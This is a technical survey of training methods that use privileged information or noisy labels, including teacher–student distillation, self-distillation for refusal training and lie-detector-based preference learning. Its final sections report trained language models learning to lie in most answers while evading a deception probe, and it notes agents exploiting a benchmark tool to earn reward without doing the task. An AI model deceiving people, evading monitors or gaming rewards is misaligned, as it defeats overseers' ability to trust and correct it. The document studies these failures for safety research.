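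The benefit also depends on how many labels are wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10H with 95% correct labels, TRAM scored 85.1% with the original W, against 85.8% without W. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that their findings carry over to cleaner data. An exception is the version of ImageNet-PI with 52% correct labels, where TRAM scored 69.7% with the original W but 66.8% when W supplied the label only where it was wrong. Training without W scored 68.3%.

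Adding uninformative data to W can also help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a random vector that identified each example, which gave the head with access to W an easy way to memorise individual labels. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. This supports Provodin and colleagues' suspicion that a gain from TRAM need not come from what W contains. However, the comparison between kinds of W shows that its content does matter, because the network's design was the same in each case.

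### Pi-DUAL: separate paths for labels and noise

TRAM's deployed head has to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. Pi-DUAL, which Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Pi-DUAL*, designed to avoid this, combines three networks during training:

```
combined score  =  (1 − gate(W)) · prediction(X)  +  gate(W) · noise(W)
```

The gate is a number between 0 and 1. Training compares only the combined score with the observed label, so the prediction network never has to match a wrong label on its own. In one example, an image of a planetarium was labeled "picket fence", and the gate was 0.97. The prediction network received only 3% of the correction it would have received with the gate at 0. The developer deploys the prediction network and discards the other two.

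| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI, 52% right | ImageNet-PI, 16% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 47.2 |
| TRAM with random identifiers | 66.8 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 53.8 |
| Pi-DUAL | 71.3 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 71.6 | 62.1 |
| Pi-DUAL, random identifiers only | 53.5 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 47.0 |

The last row works as a placebo test, since it keeps Pi-DUAL's design but removes the real W. Nearly all of the gain disappears on ImageNet-PI and most of it on CIFAR-10H, so the information in W did improve the student on those datasets. About three quarters of the gain remains on CIFAR-10N, where early-learning regularization, which doesn't use W, did better still, at 86.6%.

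Pi-DUAL can also find wrong labels for a developer to recheck. On CIFAR-10H, ranking the training examples by their gate values separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.810 for ranking by the confidence of an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-100N, where W is weaker, ranking by gate values gave only 0.726.

Wang and colleagues assume that mistakes depend on W alone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as a measurement shaped by the item, the annotator and the context. It describes earlier models in which hard items and unreliable annotators jointly produce errors. For example, a hurried reviewer may judge plain answers well but miss lies in hedged ones.

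In a small example of what can go wrong, 20% of both plain and hedged answers are deceptive, as before. A careful reviewer labels a random half of each kind, all correctly. A hurried reviewer labels the rest and misses half of the deceptive hedged answers. W records only which reviewer labeled each answer. A student trained without W learns deception rates of 20% for plain answers and 15% for hedged ones.

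Pi-DUAL can match all the observed rates, but only by treating the careful reviewer's labels as noise. The careful reviewer's rate is the same for both kinds of answer, so the noise network can reproduce it from the reviewer's identity. The hurried reviewer's rate differs between the two kinds, and only the prediction network has access to the kind. If the gate fits the hurried reviewer's labels entirely with the prediction network, that network learns 20% and 10%, which is worse than ignoring W. In a real task, the careful reviewer's labels would also depend on much in the text that the noise network has no access to, which would push the gate toward fitting them with the prediction network. But nothing in the objective indicates which reviewer is right.

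Research on crowdsourced labels offers a more explicit correction, called forward correction. Training passes the model's prediction through a model of the annotator's errors, then compares the result with the observed label. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes this as perhaps the most common approach of its kind. If a reviewer misses half of all lies, a predicted deception rate of 20% becomes an expected rate of 10% in the labels, so the student can learn the true rate. The same paper notes that many such methods estimate annotators' errors without using the item's features. These methods would apply the same correction to plain and hedged answers.

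A developer may be able to check whether W helps before choosing a method. Bokov and colleagues propose a measure that compares how well models with and without W explain the training labels, averaged over all the functions that the model allows. In one test, they corrupted labels near a circular boundary and used a noisy estimate of each point's distance from the boundary as W. The model used W to give points near the boundary less influence. As they made W noisier, both the accuracy gain and the proposed measure fell towards zero. The test had only 50 training points. They also fixed the correct link between W and label reliability in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when W is systematically misleading.

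### Weighting the teacher by its reliability

A developer who keeps a separate teacher can vary how closely the student imitates the teacher on each example. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance did this for classifiers that sort short videos, for example to find inappropriate content. In their method, confidence-aware privileged feature distillation (*CPFD*), the student sees video frames and text, while the teacher also sees signals that are resource-intensive or arrive late, such as the outputs of older classifiers and users' reactions.

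The student minimises the same weighted sum as in generalized distillation, with weight α on imitating the teacher's scores and 1 − α on matching the human label. Plain distillation uses the same α for every video, but here α falls as the teacher's loss against the human label rises. The simplest version sets α to 0.9 when that loss is below a threshold and to 0.1 otherwise. "Confidence" therefore means agreement with the human label, so the teacher's scores get little weight when they strongly favour a different label.

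The team tested the method on five tasks, each with 5 to 20 million labelled videos. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant videos that the model finds. Most of the benefit came from distillation itself. On average, the method improved F1 by 6.8% over training without a teacher and by 2.3% over plain distillation, both in relative terms. Most of the 2.3% came from one task, which gained 7.3%, and another task showed no gain. In a five-day live test on one task, human reviewers confirmed 19.8% of the videos flagged by the model trained without a teacher, 26.9% with plain distillation and 28.0% with the weighted version.

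The weighting can also introduce an error when the teacher and the labels are both correct, because α depends on the label. The calibrated teacher from the plain-and-hedged example gives unflagged hedged answers a score of 9.5%. When such an answer is honest, the teacher's loss is small, and the student mostly follows the teacher's score. When it is deceptive, the loss is large, and the student mostly follows the label. The student's average target for these answers is therefore 16.4% instead of the correct 9.5%. Over all answers, with the simple threshold rule, the student learns 18.9% for plain answers and 23.4% for hedged ones, while a fixed α would give the correct 20% for both. The error matters little for a classifier with a well-chosen cut-off, but more for a system that uses the score as a reward.

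Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances*, use a stricter test of reliability. Their task is to follow an object through a video. The student compares each new frame with pictures of the object from four earlier frames. For the teacher, they replace two of these with exact pictures from the current frame and a later one. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal features, with a weight that depends on how well each model's predicted box overlaps the true box:

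```
weight  =  (teacher's overlap − student's overlap) / 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1
           ×  √(teacher's overlap)
```

If the teacher's overlap is 0.64 and the student's is 0.59, the weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the student does at least as well as the teacher, the weight is zero. The training code treats the weight as a constant when it updates the student. Otherwise the student could lower its loss by placing its box badly, which would reduce the weight.

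The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher isn't frozen as it is in two-stage training. But unlike in coupled training, the student can't directly change the teacher's output to make it easier to match.

| Training | LaSOT | LaSOT extension |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 73.0 | 52.7 |
| Teacher with past frames only | 73.2 | 52.6 |
| Privileged teacher, equal weights | 75.0 | 54.6 |
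| Privileged teacher, reliability weights | 75.4 | 55.4 |

The scores summarise how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones on two sets of long videos. A teacher without privileged pictures added almost nothing, so the gain came from the pictures rather than from having a teacher. Reliability weighting supplied about a quarter of the total gain, averaged over the two sets.

Both weighting methods need a label for every example they weight. A developer with 200 expert verdicts and 10,000 unreviewed conversations couldn't calculate weights for the unreviewed ones. The developer would have to predict the teacher's reliability on them from the 200 verdicts, and that prediction could overfit just as the teacher can.

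### What each method assumes

| Method | Error it handles | Needs trusted labels? | Needs unlabelled data? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM | Wrong labels that a network would otherwise memorise | No | No | W predicts the correct labels too, so the shared layers learn little from X |
| Pi-DUAL | Wrong labels that W can identify | No | No | Mistakes depend on X as well as W |
| Reliability-weighted distillation | A teacher that is wrong on some examples | Yes, for every weighted example | No | The labels and the teacher make the same mistakes |
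| Coupled training | A teacher that overfits W | Yes, a small set | Yes | The trusted labels are biased, or too few to choose λ well |

TRAM and Pi-DUAL can train on noisy labels alone. Their developers also tuned them on noisy labels and used correct labels only to measure final accuracy. A safety team would still need some trusted labels to check whether either method had worked.

### When the reliability estimate shares the teacher's blind spot

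In the tracking experiments, the true boxes provided a standard independent of the teacher. Human judgments of deception may not be independent of a probe, because hedged wording that causes the probe to err may also mislead the person checking it.

Suppose reviewers miss exactly the lies that the probe misses. They never label an honest answer deceptive, but among hedged answers they catch only the 60% of lies that the probe flags. A teacher trained on their verdicts learns to classify every unflagged answer as honest. On every missed lie, the teacher's prediction matches the label, so its loss is zero and the rule from *CPFD* gives the teacher its highest weight.

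With a fixed weight, the student would learn a deception rate of 12% for hedged answers, whose true rate is 20%. The threshold rule lowers this to 9.6%, because it also gives the label more weight than the teacher's estimate on honest answers that the probe flagged by mistake. A correct teacher wouldn't solve the problem. If the teacher gave a lie a 95% chance of being deceptive but the reviewer had labelled it honest, the rule would treat the teacher as unreliable, and the student's target would be 9.5%.

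*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes TRACE, which scores the reliability of an observed label separately from that of its proposed replacement. It uses agreement between two networks to help judge the observed label, and the replacement's confidence to judge the replacement. Separate scores help when a correction might be worse than the original label. But two networks trained on the same verdicts can learn the same mistake and agree on it with high confidence, so their agreement is no substitute for an independent standard.

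Pi-DUAL would also miss these errors if every reviewer made them, because the reviewer's identity and speed wouldn't distinguish the wrong labels from the right ones. To detect the errors, the developer needs verdicts that hedging doesn't distort, such as those from checking answers against facts the reviewers never saw. These checks have to include a random sample of answers on which the probe and the reviewers agree, because checking only disagreements wouldn't find lies that both missed.

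## Joint training of language models with privileged context

A language model can receive a training-only signal as text in its prompt. This text, called privileged context, might be the solution to a maths problem, a record of a stronger model's actions on the same task, or an instruction to refuse a request. The same model serves as the teacher when the text is in its prompt and as the student when it isn't.

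### π-Distill

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, by Penaloza and colleagues, introduced a joint training method called π-Distill. Developers often train a small model to imitate a much stronger one so that it can work as an agent, completing tasks by calling software tools. Some providers hide the stronger model's reasoning, so developers can record only its actions. Penaloza and colleagues turned such records into three kinds of privileged context: tool calls with their arguments, tool names alone, and a hint that the small model writes by summarising the record.

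Teacher and student share one set of weights and train at the same time. The teacher attempts a task with the context in its prompt, the test environment gives the attempt o a reward R, and training maximises a weighted sum of two objectives:

```
teacher:   J_T  =  E[ R(o) ]                            −  β · KL(teacher ‖ student)
student:   J_S  =  E[ R(o) · student(o) / teacher(o) ]  −  β · KL(teacher ‖ student)

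maximise   α · J_T  +  (1 − α) · J_S
```

With the ratio, the first term of J_S uses the teacher's attempts to estimate the reward that the student would earn without the context. Both penalties measure the same divergence, but the one in J_T treats the student's probabilities as fixed and moves the teacher towards them, while the one in J_S moves the student towards the teacher. The mixing weight α balances the two objectives. At α = 0 only J_S counts, and at α = 1 only J_T counts, so the student improves only because it shares the teacher's weights.

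Penaloza and colleagues trained agents on two benchmarks. In the retail part of τ-Bench, which has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks, an agent helps simulated shoppers. Travel Planner has 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks. The researchers also tested the shopping agents on 50 airline tasks from τ-Bench. The table shows the percentage scores for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

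| Training | Travel Planner | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Imitating actions, then RL | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Imitating actions and reasoning, then RL | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

The best π-Distill agents beat the strongest baseline by 11.8 points on Travel Planner and 2.0 on retail, even though that baseline had access to the stronger model's reasoning and π-Distill did not. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the best margins were 7.4 and 2.0 points. The airline scores varied too much between runs to rank the methods. Penaloza and colleagues scored every method over its best three consecutive checkpoints, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

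The baselines in the table have two phases, but neither phase uses a teacher with privileged context. In an appendix experiment closer to two-stage training, Penaloza and colleagues trained the teacher first and then fitted the student to the teacher's successful attempts. On the retail tasks, this student did better than one that had imitated only the stronger model's actions, but worse than one that had also imitated its reasoning. When the student also learned from the teacher's failures, it did better than both. The best result came from training the teacher alone with shared weights. Weight sharing may therefore account for much of π-Distill's advantage, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the teacher to the student.

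Penaloza and colleagues also tried alternating between teacher and student updates, as coupled training does, but found it hard to stop the two from collapsing onto each other. A similar collapse occurred in π-Distill at α = 1 when the context contained only tool names. The teacher learned to ignore the context, and the agent did worse than one trained by RL alone. In coupled training, the teacher can safely copy the student because the student still learns from the trusted labels, whereas π-Distill at α = 1 has no separate student objective.

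Training both the teacher and the student was the most reliable choice. The setting α = 0.5 gave the best result in six or seven of 16 comparisons (the paper gives both figures) and the worst in only one. Joint training also helped when the context initially made the model do worse than it did with no context, as some kinds did for Qwen3-8B on Travel Planner. Training the teacher let it learn to use that context, whereas training only the student often failed.

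### On-policy self-distillation

In π-Distill the teacher writes the attempts. On-policy self-distillation has the student write them, and the teacher only scores them. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed it for maths problems that come with reference solutions. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, describe the procedure in detail:

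1. The student receives the problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. At each position in the answer, it computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

```
loss  =  average over positions of
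         KL( teacher(next token | problem, solution, answer so far)
             ‖ student(next token | problem, answer so far) )
```

If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 2%, the update lowers the student's probability for that token. The student gets a correction like this at every position, whereas reinforcement learning on such problems typically gives one reward for the whole answer. Because the student wrote the answer, it also learns how to continue after its own mistakes, which it would not practise by imitating finished solutions.

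Using self-distillation, Zhao and colleagues matched or exceeded the maths results of reinforcement learning with one short answer per problem, while the reinforcement-learning baseline used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. It is less clear that self-distillation saves computing time, because Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and a reinforcement-learning step took 11.2.

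When the teacher is frozen, this isn't joint training in the sense used so far. The student's answers determine which text the teacher scores, but not how the teacher scores it. In other versions, the teacher's weights follow the student's, often as a slow moving average. The student then affects the teacher, but no part of the objective refits the teacher to the student or to trusted labels.

Penaloza and colleagues tested a version that shares the current weights, keeps the reward, and penalizes divergence from the teacher. On Qwen3-8B it scored 37.5% on Travel Planner and 27.3% on retail, below all three π-Distill settings. The earlier finding that the information in the context best predicts success applies to this version, while for π-Distill a small initial gap between teacher and student mattered more.

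### The imitation gap

The averaging argument for predictions can fail for actions, because the average of several correct actions may not be a good one. Robert and Qader call this problem the imitation gap, a term Weihs and colleagues introduced in earlier work on imitation.

Suppose a shopper with ten orders asks to return one without giving its number. The teacher's context contains the right number, so the teacher processes the return immediately. A student that learns the average of the teacher's actions picks an order at random and is right one time in ten. The student could ask which order the shopper means, but it doesn't learn to do so because the teacher never asks. The student therefore learns a bad policy even though the teacher makes no mistakes.

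This problem remains when the student writes the attempts. If the student asks for the order number, a teacher that already has the number may give that question a low probability, and training then discourages the student from asking. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work that traces failures of on-policy self-distillation in maths to this kind of averaging.

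Joint training can help because the teacher can change its behaviour. In the example, suppose the student asks half the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the right order immediately in 5% of attempts. The teacher gets a reward of 1 whether it asks first or acts immediately. With β = 0.25, π-Distill's teacher objective is about 0.83 for a teacher that always asks and 0.25 for one that always acts immediately. The penalty therefore pushes the teacher towards the successful behaviour that the student can copy. This follows from the objective, but Penaloza and colleagues did not test it in isolation, and it requires the student to ask at least occasionally.

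Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it from what it receives in deployment. In their example, a driving agent learned from the exact layout of the road and then taught an agent that had only a camera. This worked because the camera image also shows the layout.

A probe score that depends only on the text could meet Robert and Qader's condition, but for the same reason the student could also learn the probe's systematic mistakes. Their work concerns correct maths solutions, so applying the condition to probes is an inference.

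### Copying the teacher's confidence

A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to search for it. It therefore gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark the points where a model checks its work or tries another approach. Shen and colleagues, whose analysis Robert and Qader summarise, measure the effect of the solution on each token as

```
log [ probability of the token with the solution / probability without it ]
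```

This is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If the solution lowers the probability of "wait" from 10% to 2%, the student learns to hesitate less and write as if it had the solution, even though it still has to find the answer.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, measured the loss in accuracy on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering. On competition maths, accuracy averaged over 16 answers per problem fell by up to 17% in relative terms, enough to take a model from 60% to about 50%. The loss grew with the amount of privileged context. According to Robert and Qader's account, the same information helped models tuned to follow instructions without long reasoning. Full solutions gave the largest gains when the model had few tokens for its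 answer, but the effect reversed as the limit rose.

Self-distillation can raise a model's average score while reducing the variety of its answers. Robert and Qader cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which it raised the success rate of a single answer from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could often solve but solved fewer of the others.

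Giving the teacher less information can help the student. In one comparison that Robert and Qader describe, a student scored 63.0 on a test of general knowledge when its teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints without the working. The teacher was a stronger model than the student, so these results may not carry over to self-distillation.

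Another method, AR-OPD, computes the teacher's probabilities with only the first half of a solution, then moves them 60% of the way towards the probabilities with the full solution. With this teacher, the student learned over 20% fewer shortcuts. The best coupled teacher is a similar mixture, with proportions that depend on λ.

### Solutions to the wrong problem

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports a placebo test in which the teacher was given the solution to a different problem. The students were Qwen3 models in "non-thinking" mode, which answers without reasoning at length first. Each student's teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, in either thinking or non-thinking mode. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores after training on 10,000 maths or science problems.

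| Teacher | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Non-thinking, correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Non-thinking, solution to another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking, correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking, no solution | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Giving the teacher the solution to a different problem improved the maths student by 8 points more than giving it the correct solution. With a thinking teacher, removing the solution made almost no difference. Comparisons between the two teacher modes are less reliable because Shrestha and Tessier used different training and generation settings for them.

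One explanation is that training brings out reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode. The student's predictions changed in ways that resembled the model's thinking behaviour more than the effect of the solution. But the resemblance was much the same when the teacher's context came from other problems, so Shrestha and Tessier do not treat it as proof of the cause. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, also substituted unrelated problems and solutions. They conclude that the gains come mainly from how the added text changes the teacher's behaviour.

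The correct solution sometimes helps. With a thinking teacher, it improved the 4-billion-parameter student on all three maths competitions in the test set, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student on two. When the smaller student trained on science problems instead, leaving out the solution gave better results on all three science tests. Shrestha and Tessier ran each condition only once and used only Qwen3 models. Robert and Qader warn that even random training signals can raise Qwen's scores, so the results need repeating on other models.

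These experiments are only partly reassuring about inherited errors. The students improved even when the solutions were for other problems, and so almost entirely wrong for the problem at hand. But those solutions had no consistent relation to the problems, so the students had no pattern of errors to learn. A harder test, which Shrestha and Tessier did not include, would use solutions that contain the same plausible mistake on every problem of a certain type.

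### OPSA: a teacher with safety instructions

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied the method to refusals and called the result OPSA. Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, which is known as the safety tax. Fu and colleagues used 40,000 prompts already labeled as harmful or benign. With each harmful prompt, the frozen teacher also received an instruction that its "only allowed action is to refuse", and with each benign prompt, an instruction to help and not to refuse. The student received only the prompt and wrote an answer, which the teacher scored token by token.

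The training-only signal is the label, because it determines which instruction the teacher receives. If benign questions about medicines were often labelled "harmful", the teacher would favour refusing them, and the student could learn to refuse such questions in general. This is an inference from the method, because Fu and colleagues varied the amount and mix of the training data but not the accuracy of the labels.

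They generated 30 candidate refusal instructions and kept the one with the highest teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful prompts for which adding the instruction changes the untrained model's answer from unsafe to safe. To test this criterion, they trained three models with each of three instructions. The weakest instruction had flip rates of 9% to 19%, and the strongest 54% to 78%. In all three models, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. For the smallest model, the share of harmful answers on the HarmBench test was 73% with the weakest instruction and 5% with the strongest.

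The flip rate does not include benign prompts, so an instruction that makes the model refuse everything would score the maximum. Refusals of benign prompts rose with the flip rate in the appendix results, although Fu and colleagues state that they did not. On one set of benign prompts, the three models refused 0.3%, 0% and 4.1% after training with the weakest instruction, and 23.5%, 19.0% and 16.5% after training with the strongest. These runs used 96 harmful prompts, far fewer than the main experiment.

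The main experiment compared OPSA with two other methods on five models. SafeChain trains on safe answers written by a larger model. ThinkSafe is closer to two-stage training. The model first writes refusals while following an instruction, the Llama-Guard classifier removes unsafe ones, and the model then trains on the remaining text without the instruction. The table averages the published results over the five models.

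| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Benign prompts refused (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

OPSA reduced harmful answers the most and nearly eliminated the average loss in reasoning, but the results varied between models. Qwen3-1.7B refused 11.9% of benign prompts with OPSA, compared with 4.6% with ThinkSafe.

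Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage over ThinkSafe to training on the student's own answers, but the methods differ in other ways. OPSA's student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while ThinkSafe's learns only from the tokens in a finished answer. OPSA's teacher also has an instruction not to refuse benign prompts, whereas ThinkSafe samples its answers to benign prompts without one. That instruction may explain part of the reduction in unnecessary refusals.

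OPSA gave the clearest protection against prefilling, an attack that forces the model's answer to begin with harmful text. It beat ThinkSafe on all five models and reduced the attack's success rate to zero on two. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the teacher and the original model differ most in the first ten tokens of an answer. Against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the model's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. On Qwen3-8B, PAIR succeeded 12.8% of the time against OPSA and 8.6% against ThinkSafe.

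The choice of instruction and the measurement of harm may also share a blind spot. Fu and colleagues used HarmBench both to measure flip rates and to evaluate the trained models, and Llama-Guard judged the answers both times. If Llama-Guard misses a certain kind of harmful answer, an instruction that produces such answers can score well at both stages. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's failures may carry over into their harm measurements.

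Later safety work has changed what the teacher receives or when it intervenes. In *StepSafe* (2026), the teacher's context includes an annotated verdict on whether to intervene, so a wrong verdict would directly misinform the teacher. *EOPSA* (2026) identifies two problems with scoring every token. The teacher's guidance becomes unreliable late in an answer that began badly, and the safety instruction changes the teacher's style, so part of the training signal is unrelated to safety.

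### A reward in place of trusted labels

Coupled training lets the student change the teacher but limits the teacher's error on trusted labels. The language-model methods differ on both points.

| Method | Can training adjust the teacher to the student? | Outside check on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled training | Yes, by refitting it | Its error on the trusted labels |
| π-Distill, α above 0 | Yes, through the penalty in J_T | The reward for its attempts |
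| Self-distillation with shared weights and a reward | Only indirectly, through the weights | None directly; the reward scores the student |
| Self-distillation with a frozen teacher, including OPSA | No | None during training |

π-Distill comes closest to coupled training. Its reward does the work of the trusted labels, and its penalty does the work of the agreement term. Raising β has roughly the effect of lowering λ, because it makes staying close to the student more important than earning reward. However, π-Distill sets no fixed limit on the teacher's error, and it needs a reward for every attempt, whereas coupled training is meant for cases with only a few trusted labels. The guarantees for coupled training don't carry over.

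A reward can also be wrong because the test that produces it is flawed. Penaloza and colleagues removed a τ-Bench tool that transfers shoppers to a human, because agents consistently exploited it to earn reward without doing the task. They also changed Travel Planner's scoring after the original version led agents into unwanted behaviour. With the faulty scoring, joint training would have made both teacher and student better at the wrong task.

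A frozen teacher's advice is only as reliable as its context and its ability to use that context. A verified maths solution provides some protection, but Fu and colleagues note that safety has no privileged signal that can serve as ground truth. A developer using OPSA could ask experts to judge the teacher's answers to a random sample of harmful and benign prompts, and reject any instruction that produces too many errors on either kind of prompt. This would catch a bad instruction before training, but would not adjust the teacher during training. Experts who judged only whether the answers fit the prompts' labels would also miss errors in the labels.

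## Lie-detector labels in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model on labels that depended on a probe, which none of the comparisons so far did. They used the lie-detector protocol outlined at the start. This is the safety experiment closest to two-stage training, because the labels are fixed before the model starts learning from them. Depending on the settings, the trained model was either mostly honest or lied in more than 85% of its answers, almost always without triggering the probe.

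### From probe scores to preference labels

Cundy and Gleave work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They built a dataset called DolusChat from 65,000 simulated conversations, each with some background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts contradict it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe on 5% of the conversations, for which the developer knows which answer is deceptive. The probe reads the original model's middle layer at the end of each answer.
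2. Label another 90% of the conversations, with a simulated expert for the answers that the probe flags and a simulated cheap reviewer for the rest. Their judgments determine which answer in each pair is "chosen" and which is "rejected".
3. Fine-tune the original model on the chosen answers. The result is called the reference model.
4. Train the reference model further on the preferences. The model in training is called the policy.
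5. Have GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to questions from the remaining 5%. GPT-4o agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

The cheap reviewer likes a lie better than the truth, and the expert strongly dislikes lies. Cundy and Gleave represent this with three rewards, which set the odds in each comparison:

```
chance of choosing the lie  =  exp(reward of lie) / (exp(reward of lie) + exp(reward of truth))
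```

| Answer | Reward | Chance of being chosen over the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 | 73% |
| Truth | 1 | – |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 | 12% |

The paper gives the last figure as 5%, but the formula gives 12%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report 12% for the same rewards, and FAR.AI's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), gives an 88% chance of choosing the truth over a flagged lie.

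In the terms used earlier, W is the probe's flag, and the probe and the reviewers together are the teacher, because they produce the labels. But no one fits this teacher to trusted labels, so nothing corrects for the lies the probe misses.

Developers have a financial reason to use such a protocol. In an example from the paper, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a probe trained on a few hundred examples catches 80% of the lies with a false positive rate of 5%. Training the probe and reviewing everything it flags takes 18,000 expert judgments. Experts who instead reviewed 18,000 answers at random would catch only 15% of the lies.

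### GRPO and DPO

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways to do the fourth step. One, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts by training a reward model to predict from the text alone which answers are labelled as better. The policy then writes eight answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the fixed pairs, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It does not use a reward model or generate new answers. Both methods penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model.

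Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lied in 22% of its answers before training. The probe for this model was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 91% at a rate of 1%. Cundy and Gleave could vary the true positive rate by moving the probe's threshold, leaving everything else unchanged.

With GRPO, the policy lied in over 85% of its answers when the lie detector's true positive rate was below about 75%. The exact threshold is uncertain because the paper gives it as about 60%, 70% and 75% in different passages. Policies were mostly honest when the rate was above 90%, including those with 1 and 3 billion parameters. At lower rates, the tests on these smaller models showed no clear effect of size.

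With DPO, the policy lied in under 25% of its answers when the probe had a realistic true positive rate. The share rose gradually as the probe missed more lies, reaching a maximum of 65% in *Avoiding AI Deception*.

The paper examines three of the policies in more detail, with 100 questions each. The third column below is derived from the rewards and shows how often the labels favour the lie in a pair.

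| Policy | True positive rate in labelling | Labels that favour the lie | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

The first two policies lied less often than the labels favoured lies. The third lied more than twice as often as its labels favoured lies, and four times as often as the original model did before probe-assisted training.

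Most of the third policy's lies scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many still scored well above typical truthful answers. A developer could catch many of these lies with a lower threshold, but it would also flag more truthful answers. The labels depend only on whether an answer crosses the threshold, so the policy gets no extra reward for scoring far below it.

### Why the average error cannot explain the result

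Suppose a policy lies without regard to the probe, so that the probe catches its lies as often as it catches those in the dataset. If t is the true positive rate, the average reward for a lie is

```
t × (−1)  +  (1 − t) × 2   =   2 − 3t
```

If the detector's true positive rate is t, lying at random has an expected reward of 2 − 3t, while telling the truth has a reward of 1. At a true positive rate of 0.7, the expected reward for lying at random is −0.1. It exceeds the reward for truth only when t is below one third. Yet the GRPO policies lied in most of their answers when the true positive rate was about twice that threshold.

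GRPO maximises the reward model's scores rather than these exact rewards, but this changes the break-even point only slightly. A reward model that couldn't distinguish flagged lies from missed ones would learn only how often the labels favour lies, which is 0.73 − 0.61t, where t is the true positive rate. At a true positive rate of 70%, the labels favour lies 30% of the time, so the reward model would score lies below the truth. It would score lies higher only at true positive rates below 38%.

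The policy must therefore have learned to tell lies that the probe tends to miss. Its lies earn more reward than the truth only if the probe flags fewer than a third of them, but the probe flags 70% of the lies in the dataset.

This is consistent with the averaging argument, which applies separately to each input. The reward model receives as input the text that determines the probe's score, so it can learn the pseudo-label defect for particular kinds of answer. Imitation and optimisation then use what it has learned in different ways.

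For example, suppose the probe never flags one kind of lie, which makes up 5% of the lies in the dataset, and flags 74% of all other lies, so its overall true positive rate is 70%. A lie of the unflagged kind is chosen over the truth 73% of the time, so this kind makes up 0.05 × 73%, or about 4%, of the chosen answers. A policy that imitates the chosen answers would tell this kind of lie about 4% of the time. A policy that maximises reward, with no penalty for changing, would tell it every time, because it always earns a reward of 2.

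Imitation passes on the teacher's errors in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, whereas optimisation reinforces errors that increase reward and can make a rare one the policy's usual behaviour.

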